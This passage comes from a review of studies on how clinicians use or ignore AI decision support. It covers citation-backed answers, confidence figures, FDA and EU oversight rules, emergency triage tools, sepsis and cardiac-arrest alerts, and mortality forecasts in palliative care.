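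The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Either way, these doctors resisted bad advice far better than most participants in the planted-error experiments. They had already chosen a dose, had no time pressure and faced advice that was wrong by a wide margin. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may have made the advice easier to reject.

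Eye-tracking gives some idea of whether the explanations contributed. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of that extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. The doctors did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice.

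These doctors looked at the explanations, but perhaps no more closely when a dose was dangerous. They probably recognised the danger by comparing that dose with the one they had just prescribed. Because every doctor saw explanations, the study cannot establish that they would have done equally well without them.

In both experiments, the doctors' opinions of the explanations were poor predictors of their behaviour. In the first, doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed explained advice no more closely than other doctors did. In the second, usefulness ratings were unrelated to where the doctors looked. Clinicians' stated wish for transparency is therefore weak evidence that transparency would change their decisions.

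Information about the decision may be more useful than information about the model. In a 2026 study of sepsis treatment, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, many critical-care clinicians second-guessed their first choice when they saw what their peers had done, particularly if the peers agreed with one another. Pointing out a patient's unusual features helped clinicians update their assessments. Clinicians can use both cues without understanding an algorithm, but the study did not measure how the cues affect decision quality, and the paper proposes testing both quantitatively.

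### Answers that come with sources

A citation should be easier for physicians to use than a heat map, because they already know how to read guidelines. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the advice came from a system called CORA, which retrieves passages, checks whether they are sufficient, and searches up to twice more if they are not. A language model then writes an answer from the ten best passages.

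With a strong model, the search adds little accuracy on standard questions. GPT-5 answered 92.7% of one set correctly on its own and 93.0% inside CORA. The gain was larger on case reports published after GPT-5's training, from 77.1% to 80.5%. For routine questions, showing sources alongside a strong model's answers is therefore useful mainly if they help physicians check those answers.

The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and its source passages, with relevant sentences highlighted and the source titles hidden. They marked every passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. This procedure made physicians consider the citations, whereas in a clinic they might notice that an answer has citations but never open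 them.

As reported earlier, accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as 110 wrong answers were corrected and 23 right answers became wrong. The citations were a useful guide to which answers to trust. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found at least one supporting passage and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

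Physicians relied more on CORA's answer when a citation seemed to support it. Adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 76.9%, but resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, compare what physicians gained in these disagreements with what they would have gained by always following CORA.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adoption of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice | Net right answers gained | Net gain from always following CORA |
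|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 78 | 98 |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 15 | 25 |

Chanda and colleagues rightly treat the fall in resistance as a safety risk, since physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. But trusting answers that seemed well supported was sensible. When only CORA or only the physician was right, CORA was right more than five times as often if a citation seemed supportive, and twice as often even without a supportive citation. In these disagreements, physicians gave up 17 right answers to follow wrong advice, but missed 61 chances to correct a wrong answer because they ignored CORA's advice.

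The experiment gives mixed support to the idea that showing evidence helps physicians catch errors. In 25 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and CORA wrong, no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and physicians kept their own answer in all but two. The citations may therefore have helped with about half of the errors that physicians were in a position to catch. But physicians also rejected 33 of 50 correct answers that seemed to lack support. When a citation did seem to support CORA's answer, physicians had little ability to tell good advice from bad, following it 77% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong.

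Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians mistake a relevant passage for one that proves the answer. For example, a passage recommending doxycycline for rosacea does not support giving it to a pregnant patient, for whom doctors generally avoid the drug. But a reader could easily take the passage as confirmation because it covers the right disease and the right drug.

Two weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain. The figure for resistance with a supportive citation comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. More seriously, the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated them as more supportive. In that case, persuasion would have caused the perceived support rather than resulted from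 it. To settle this, the researchers propose an experiment that would show right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

Other research gives some reason to suspect a causal effect. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations increased lay people's trust in a language model's answers. They also cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists defer more quickly to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Nagendran and colleagues describe a non-clinical experiment in which explanations made advice more influential, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. In each case the presence of an explanation or source seems to have mattered more than its content. The saved-effort theory would predict this, because checking a footnote takes much longer than noticing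 it.

### Stated confidence

A confidence figure does not explain a tool's advice, but it can help a clinician decide whether to follow it in a particular case. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a clinician is right in 800 and a tool in 875. The tool is right in 665 of the 700 cases where it displays high confidence (95%) and in 210 of the 300 where it displays low confidence (70%). If the clinician is right 80% of the time in both groups, the best policy is to follow the tool when its confidence is high and ignore it otherwise. This gives 665 + 240 = 905 right answers, more than either achieves alone.

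The gain depends on the figures being calibrated, so that the tool is right about 95% of the time when it displays 95%, and on the cases that are hard for the tool not being equally hard for the clinician. If the clinician were right in only 65% of the low-confidence cases, they would give 195 right answers against the tool's 210, and ignoring the tool would lead to more errors.

Studies suggest that clinicians don't use such figures well. Many radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal's group overrode confident predictions that they knew to be well calibrated. Participants in the Swedish eardrum study, by contrast, often gave up right answers because of invented probabilities. The breast-screening readers' response to low suspicion scores suggested that low numbers may influence people too.

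None of these studies compared the same advice with and without a confidence figure, so they cannot isolate the figure's effect. They also conflate the patient's probability of having a condition with the tool's confidence in that estimate. A 30% probability of embolism doesn't show whether the estimate draws on data from thousands of similar patients or almost none, and a clinician would need to know that before trusting it. Unexplained survival estimates, like those researchers have shown to oncologists, omit the same information. One alternative is to show how often the tool was right in similar past cases.

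Without reliable figures, clinicians have to judge a tool by reading its output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to evaluate case analyses by several language models and by other physicians. The physicians rated models with higher medical benchmark scores as more capable, but the differences in their ratings shrank among the highest-scoring models. Physicians may therefore struggle to tell a good model from a better one by reading alone, although higher scores may also reflect abilities that matter little in practice.

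### Where the law relies on transparency

American law comes close to adopting the argument for transparency, since independent review by clinicians is one of the criteria for exempting software from device regulation. In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption. The new guidance, which the law firm Cooley calls an incremental update in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), discusses automation bias under the independent-review criterion.

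The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the data it needs, how the developers built the algorithm, and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. These recommendations are more useful than a demand for heat maps would be, because study results help a clinician judge how often to trust the tool, and a warning about a missing blood test shows when to doubt a particular recommendation.

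The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, provided the software meets the other criteria. It still treats software as a device if it predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

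For software that qualifies, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. The most troubling experimental evidence concerns the clinician's review. CORA's users usually gave up their own right answer when a wrong one looked well sourced, even though an adviser like CORA, which displays the passages behind each answer, seems well suited to an independent-review test. Under the guidance, developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion, but they do not have to show that clinicians reject the software's wrong advice. The rules for newer tools may change, since the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

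Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Act requires this oversight in addition to accuracy and other requirements, whereas in the United States, being open to independent review helps software qualify for exemption from device regulation. The European law therefore depends less on clinicians catching errors.

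Article 14 does not yet apply to these tools. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists medical devices among those products.

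Knowing about automation bias also does not reliably prevent it. Students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions despite being warned that the aid could fail, and planted errors made physicians in Qazi's study less accurate even after 20 hours of training. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance sets a minimum share of a tool's errors that clinicians must be able to catch.

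## Triage and alerts in working emergency departments

The FDA's doubt that clinicians have time to review urgent advice applies most clearly to triage. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a small study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took an average of 2.4 minutes and never more than five. A nurse who spent half a minute reading a tool's reasons would use about a fifth of the average triage time. Records from working departments are better evidence than timed laboratory experiments of how nurses and doctors respond to advice under this kind of pressure.

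### How nurses sort patients

A triage nurse asks what is wrong, measures the patient's vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level) and assigns a level of urgency. More than 70% of American departments use a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for those at high risk who should not wait. For other patients, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource they will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Badly abnormal vital signs are a reason to consider a more urgent level.

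The triage level largely determines how long the patient waits. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor within minutes, and those with minor problems often go to a separate area for quick treatment. Patients at level 3, who make up 50% to 70% of the total, have an uncertain course and wait a long time. If the nurse puts the breathless man with heart failure at level 3, he waits in the longest queue while the clot in his lung goes untreated.

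*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Nurses put 61.4% of patients at level 3. The researchers determined the correct level for each patient from the treatment that patient later received. By that standard, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. Under-triage is the more dangerous error because it delays care, and earlier research links it to more illness and death. Only 66% of critically ill patients received a level of 1 or 2.

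This standard relies on hindsight, so a patient who collapses three hours after arrival counts as under-triaged even if nobody could have foreseen it. But some patients' records contained a clue. Nearly 12,000 patients at level 3 turned out to need concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar, and just over half of them were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Software can check a medication list faster than a nurse can. The rate of under-triage also varied threefold between departments, so there is room for improvement even if some cases are unforeseeable.

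### A triage tool in three departments

The largest study of such software in use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, which Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They studied 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system, comparing the 180 days before each department introduced a triage tool with the 180 days after.

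The triage tool described by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probabilities of critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical illness or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language, and accepts it or chooses another level.

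The table combines Taylor's results with percentages calculated from the visit counts that Levin and colleagues give.

| Measure | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients rated level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| All patients rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All patients rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

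Here nurses caught more critically ill patients while rating a smaller share of people as urgent. This suggests that they became better at telling patients apart, since nurses who were only more cautious would have caught more by rating more people as urgent. There was no significant change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

The study had no control group, and the periods before and after the tool's introduction differed in other ways. The first department started using it in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, so for both, the "before" period included the winter and the "after" period included the summer. Winter brings more pneumonia and summer more minor injuries, which could account for some of the extra low-urgency ratings. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge seasonal trends as a possible source of error. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, reports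 that the most urgent patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. That seems a large effect for a recommendation on a triage screen, and the supply of intensive-care beds may also have changed.

The tool may also have changed what the lower levels mean. For example, a young adult with a kidney stone needs blood tests, a scan and an intravenous painkiller but will almost certainly go home. Needing three resources puts this patient at level 3 on the Emergency Severity Index, whereas a low probability of admission moves the tool's recommendation towards level 4. This difference in definition could explain some of the move out of the crowded middle level. The change may still be useful, since such patients can safely go through a faster stream, but it would not mean that nurses had previously misjudged them.

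The researchers did not follow patients after they left the department, so the study cannot show whether better triage led to better health. Several of the people involved also have a financial interest in the tool. Johns Hopkins University developed it and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. According to the declarations in Levin's paper, the university, Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties, Levin and Hinson work for a second Danaher subsidiary, and Taylor has research funding from a third. Danaher also funded the paper, which estimates that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million or by $0.9 million, depending on how one counts costs. Both estimates depend on a 9.6% rise in visits, which the paper attributes to the tool. But emergency visits fell across the United States early in the pandemic, and the first department's "before" period began in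 late 2020, so some of the rise might have happened without the tool.

Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports a Turkish study that randomly assigned 18,000 patients to AI-supported triage or to one of two standard scales, which should prevent seasonal differences between the groups. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI support than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard scales. This is hard to accept because the narrow confidence interval implies that roughly 6% of the Manchester group died in the department. In four large American health systems that other researchers studied, between 0.4% and 1.6% of emergency and hospital patients died during their whole stay.

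There is little other research to compare with these two studies. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched six databases for studies published from 2014 to 2024 on how AI triage affects workload, safety or accuracy, and found eight that met their criteria.

### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who frequently agreed with it generally outperformed the tool alone, while those with lower agreement rates did worse than the tool.

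Good nurses would often agree with a good triage tool even if they never looked at it, so better performance among nurses who agree with the tool doesn't show that the tool improved their judgement. Suppose a tool picks the right triage level for 80% of patients, one nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and neither looks at the tool. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's and they never choose the same wrong level as the tool, the better nurse will agree with it 72% of the time and the weaker one 48%. Taylor and colleagues likewise write that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool).

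A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool, so nurses who did better must have gained their advantage in the cases where they overruled it. They were still exercising good judgement, and would have done worse if they had agreed more. The low-agreement nurses scored lower than the tool. Assuming that Taylor's team scored nurse and tool on the same patients, these nurses would have matched the tool's score by always accepting its advice. An instruction to agree more often would therefore help the low-agreement nurses but harm those who outperformed the tool.

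A department could test whether the tool itself improved decisions by hiding its recommendation for randomly chosen patients and comparing each nurse's ratings with and without it.

### A language-model tool that staff used less and less

Agreement matters only if clinicians look at the advice. A 2026 evaluation in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, an emergency-department tool based on a large language model, covered 1,138 patients. Use fell from 68% to 30%, and the odds that a clinician would use the tool fell by 28% with each hour on shift. At that rate, a clinician who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% five hours later. The tool made no difference to how long patients stayed in the department.

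Distrust alone would not explain the hourly decline within each shift, because a clinician who had found the advice poor would have no reason to trust it again the next morning. Tiredness or a growing backlog fits better. But hours worked may reflect several things, since departments often fill up as the day goes on and clinicians late in a shift are partly finishing off earlier patients. Whatever the reason, this sort of tool would give the least help when clinicians are most tired and probably most need it.

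The unchanged length of stay is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. If a tool saved 20 minutes whenever clinicians used it, and they used it for half their patients, the average saving would be 10 minutes. Stays vary widely. In Taylor's departments, the middle half lasted from about three hours to more than eight, so a study of 1,138 patients could not reliably detect a saving that small.

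### Forecasting who will need a bed

Triage data can also help forecast which patients will need admission, so that the hospital can prepare beds. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025), in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*, compares forecasts by triage nurses and a machine-learning model at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The nurses gave a yes-or-no forecast for 46,912 visits over two months in 2024. The model was trained on 1.8 million earlier visits.

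The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Judging by these figures, only about one patient in five needed admission, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 80% of the time. Both percentages therefore make performance look better than it was, and the number of patients each identified is more useful. Out of 1,000 patients, about 196 needed admission. The nurses identified 127 of them (64.8%) and the model 139 (70.8%). The model also raised fewer false alarms, about 89 compared with the nurses' 115.

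Adding the nurses' forecasts did not improve the model's, even though nurses see things that a record leaves out, such as how ill someone looks. The researchers suspected that the yes-or-no format was the reason. A nurse who is almost certain and one who is guessing both tick "yes", so a model can't give more weight to the first. The nurse and the model also use much of the same evidence, so the nurse has less to add.

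The experiment did not measure reliance, because the nurses never saw the model's forecasts. The trade publication DHInsights noted that the model ran offline and affected no triage decision or bed assignment. The result supports leaving bed forecasts to software, which would also save nurses a task, but it does not support letting software do triage. Doctors decide on admission later, for reasons that include whether anyone is at home to look after the patient, and a patient may need urgent attention without needing a bed.

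### Sepsis alerts

Unlike a triage recommendation, which appears when the nurse has to enter a level anyway, an alert interrupts other work. Sepsis alerts are the best-studied example. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments and found its sensitivity too low to be useful.

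Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alert that follows the order gives them little new information.

In 2022, Epic released a replacement for its sepsis prediction model that uses a different statistical method and that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits and hospital stays in four health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old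 model at the same sensitivity.

The burden on staff varies a good deal between hospitals. Out of every 1,000 patients at the University of Michigan, the new model would correctly flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis, along with some 160 without it. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, it would correctly flag 21 of the 35 with sepsis, along with about 60 without it. One patient can also trigger many alerts, because the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. If every high score produced an alert, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

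The new model is also unreliable in the first hour of a visit, when emergency staff most need help, unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded the 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count. A doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would risk an omission error with some patients who were already septic on arrival.

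Even the figures for correct alerts may be too high. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Sepsis rates did not rise after hospitals introduced the new model, which is somewhat reassuring, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so the comparison did not include a period without alerts.

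Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after too many false or repeated ones. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department whose first sepsis alert, based on simple rules, produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. To avoid alert fatigue with the replacement, the developers accepted a threshold that missed more cases, catching 76% instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

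The term "fatigue" covers two kinds of behaviour. A doctor who knows that only one alert in eight is right may reasonably respond with a quick look at the patient instead of a full work-up. Another may close an alert without reading it because it is the thirtieth that day. The first doctor would respond faster to a very high score, while the second would treat all alerts alike and respond less as they accumulated during the day. Hospitals could look for these patterns in the scores and times that the software stores. More accurate alerts would change the first doctor's response almost at once, but the second would first have to start reading them again.

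### Cardiac-arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers

The Copenhagen trial that Hildt describes is the clearest randomised test of whether emergency staff act on alerts. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert on each call in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, were told to send an ambulance and a physician at once if they heeded an alert, but they were free to ignore it.

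Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15).

The alerts had little room to improve recognition, because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine out of ten of those without help. Across all calls, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests and the software recognised 85.0%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but the difference would have been only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, compared with about 30 expected at the control group's rate. By this rough calculation, they adopted the software's correct advice in about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed,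 although the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 70%.

The timing of recognition is better evidence that dispatchers paid the alerts little attention. They recognised an arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared. In the control group, the software recorded when it would have displayed an alert, and dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after that moment. If most dispatchers had acted on the alerts as instructed, the delay would have shrunk to a few seconds.

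In the alert group, 82% of alerts were false, meaning that they did not correspond to a confirmed arrest. When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 56% of the time. But Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had seen and obeyed every alert in both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest, raising the total number of emergency dispatches by 2.7%. This increase is smaller than one might expect from the false-alert rate because nearly two-thirds of the false alerts concerned callers who received a full response anyway.

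Many ambulance services would probably accept 28 extra journeys for an earlier chance to restart someone's heart, if they had the vehicles. But a dispatcher handling a single call sees the choice differently, knowing that four of the last five alerts were wrong. Ignoring the next alert can be a reasonable guess about that caller, even if ignoring alerts is a bad policy for the city. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training and that the software needed to produce fewer false alerts.

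### Over-reliance or non-use

In emergency care, clinicians' failure to use decision support is better documented than their over-reliance on it. Dispatchers mostly ignored correct alerts, staff used SHAKED less as their shifts went on, and clinicians disengaged in response to a poor sepsis alert. None of these studies documents widespread harm from following wrong advice.

Part of the reason may be that non-use is easier to see than mistaken acceptance, because the log records unopened tools and dismissed alerts. Accepting a wrong triage level leaves the same entry as accepting a right one, so the mistake comes to light only if the patient deteriorates and someone goes back to check. Even with the tool, nurses in Taylor's study gave 16.9% of critically ill patients a level of 3 or lower. Readers cannot tell from the overall percentages how many of those patients the tool had also rated too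 low, or how many the nurse would have rated correctly without it.

The kind of advice probably affects whether clinicians under-rely or over-rely on it. Responding to an alert takes extra work, so a busy clinician can most easily ignore it, whereas a triage tool suggests a level just when the nurse has to enter one, which makes accepting it the easiest response. The saved-effort theory therefore predicts under-reliance on alerts and over-reliance on triage recommendations, sometimes by the same nurse. The evidence on alerts fits this prediction, but it remains unclear whether nurses over-rely on triage recommendations. This question has become more important as these tools move patients into low-urgency streams, because a critically ill patient whom both tool and nurse rate at level 4 may wait some time before anyone reassesses them.

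Hospitals that want to know which failure they have usually check their agreement logs, but these can't provide the adoption or resistance rate if nurses don't record their own choice before seeing the tool's. Suppose two departments each see 1,000 patients, and nurses in both accept the tool's level for 900 of them. In the first department, the nurses would have chosen the same level without the tool for 880 of those patients, so the tool changed 20 decisions. In the second, they would have done so for 600, so the tool changed 300 decisions, but the two logs are identical.

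Logs can still show that use is falling, that one nurse accepts every suggestion, or that acceptance rises when the waiting room is full. If a hospital links them to patient outcomes, it can also check who tended to be right when nurse and tool disagreed. But this check is flawed because the nurse's decision affects the outcome. When a nurse overrules the tool and rates a patient level 2, prompt treatment may keep that patient out of intensive care, and the nurse's rating will then look too urgent in the record.

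The Copenhagen researchers avoided much of this difficulty by recording alerts that dispatchers could not see. A triage tool could do the same by calculating a level for every patient but hiding it for a random tenth. If nurses chose the same level as the tool 60% of the time when it was hidden and 90% of the time when it was visible, the tool would be changing about 30 decisions in every 100. Hospitals could get a rougher estimate without hiding anything, by running the tool on patient records from before they installed it.

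## Predicted risk of death and palliative care decisions

Clinicians can check a forecast of death against what later happens to the patient, but they cannot judge the timing of a conversation about dying in the same way, because the right time depends partly on what the patient wants.

*Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* (Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues, 2026) describes palliative care as improving the quality of life of people with life-limiting conditions, and of their families, by addressing physical, psychological, social and spiritual needs. It can begin at diagnosis and continue alongside treatment of the disease. Hospice care is for people close to death. Patients often reach palliative care through a referral to a specialist team or through a serious illness conversation, which is a documented talk about how they understand their illness and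 what matters to them.

About 40% of patients with advanced cancer die without palliative care or advance care planning (discussing and recording wishes about future treatment), according to Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. *Improving palliative care with deep learning* reports that about 80% of Americans would like to spend their last days at home, but only 20% do.

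Doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live. Parikh and colleagues cite research in which clinicians significantly overestimated survival for up to 70% of their patients. Attachment to patients may contribute. For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (2025), Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues interviewed 19 oncology staff. A social worker had seen oncologists who loved their patients struggle to tell them that there was no more treatment to give. A specialist in digestive cancers admitted to a weakness with newly diagnosed inpatients, whom the team tries to get well enough to start chemotherapy.

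More accurate forecasts might correct doctors' overoptimism, but they don't remove the other obstacles to these conversations. Doctors lack time, worry about upsetting patients, and often believe that the conversations belong in the last weeks of life.

### How a risk score becomes a prompt

A mortality tool uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of death within a set period. Someone must choose the probability at which the software prompts a clinician to act. In a large trial at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, the researchers set this threshold at a 10% risk of death within 180 days. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* that 35.2% of the patients the tool flagged had died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3.4% of the others.

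The tool was good at ranking patients by risk. But nearly two-thirds of the flagged patients were still alive, and because the unflagged group was eight times as large, it accounted for 44% of all deaths. A lower threshold would have flagged more of the patients who died, but it would also have produced more prompts. Measuring the tool's accuracy can't determine which threshold to use, because the choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a conversation than to hold it a year early, and on how many conversations the staff have time for.

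### Forecasting death and recognising need

Predicting a patient's risk of death also does not settle how to treat them. A nurse practitioner in Krishnamurthy's study described a man with a bone infection and a very limited prognosis from his cancer. A vascular surgeon wanted to amputate. A six-month mortality forecast might have made the surgeon pause and call the oncologist, but it could not have established whether the man would accept an amputation given the time he had left.

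*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* compared a machine-learning tool's predictions of death within a year with doctors' judgements of patients' needs. Twenty primary care physicians in Boston reviewed their own patients, most of whom had chronic illnesses such as heart failure or dementia, without knowing which ones the tool had flagged as likely to die. They judged that a serious illness conversation was appropriate for 179 of 284 patients.

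| | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Physician: conversation appropriate | 123 | 56 |
| Physician: not needed now | 22 | 83 |

The researchers call this substantial agreement, but they chose similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients. The physicians wanted a conversation with 40% of the low-risk patients. If the same percentage applies across the whole practice, where low-risk patients seem likely to greatly outnumber high-risk ones, the algorithm would not flag most of the patients whose doctors think they need a conversation.

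Some of the 22 disagreements in the other direction were not errors by the tool. The physicians described 14 of these patients as stable or fairly robust, which may be the overoptimism that the tool should correct. Two already had palliative care, and for one patient the physician thought the conversation would be too hard emotionally, a judgement that has little to do with how long the patient will live.

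Patients may care less about their predicted risk of death than the designers of prediction tools do. *An Exploratory Qualitative Study of Computer Screening to Support Decision-Making* reports interviews in Scotland which suggest that people with incurable disease think their need for care matters more than their prognosis. But a social worker in Krishnamurthy's study said that many Chinese immigrant patients ask how much time they have, so that they can prepare a funeral and speak to relatives.

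### Better estimates and unchanged decisions

In 2023, Parikh and colleagues tested whether a forecast changes decisions by giving 51 American oncologists three vignettes about patients with advanced lung cancer. One described a 65-year-old waitress whose cancer had spread to her liver. The oncologists estimated her life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer her to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning. They then read the same vignette with an added sentence giving an unexplained forecast, supposedly from a predictive algorithm, and answered again.

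The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of the figure from a published lung cancer index, which they had adjusted for later improvements in treatment. The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Accuracy varied with the form of the forecast. It reached 82.3% when the forecast gave a range in months, such as "18 to 24 months", and 88.2% when the forecast also compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients. With the comparison alone ("a poor prognosis"), accuracy was 56.8%.

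These gains show that the oncologists accepted the advice, but they are weak evidence that forecasts make prognoses more accurate. The supposed algorithm's ranges were centred on the same adjusted index that the researchers used for scoring. The index figure for the waitress was 21 months, so any answer from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, and an oncologist who copied any number from the advised range was certain to be marked correct. The vignettes had no real survival times to compare with, so the oncologists' measured accuracy would have improved just as much if the index had been wrong.

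The clinicians changed only about 1.3% of their 153 recommendations on care planning (two) and 0.7% of their 153 recommendations on referral (one).

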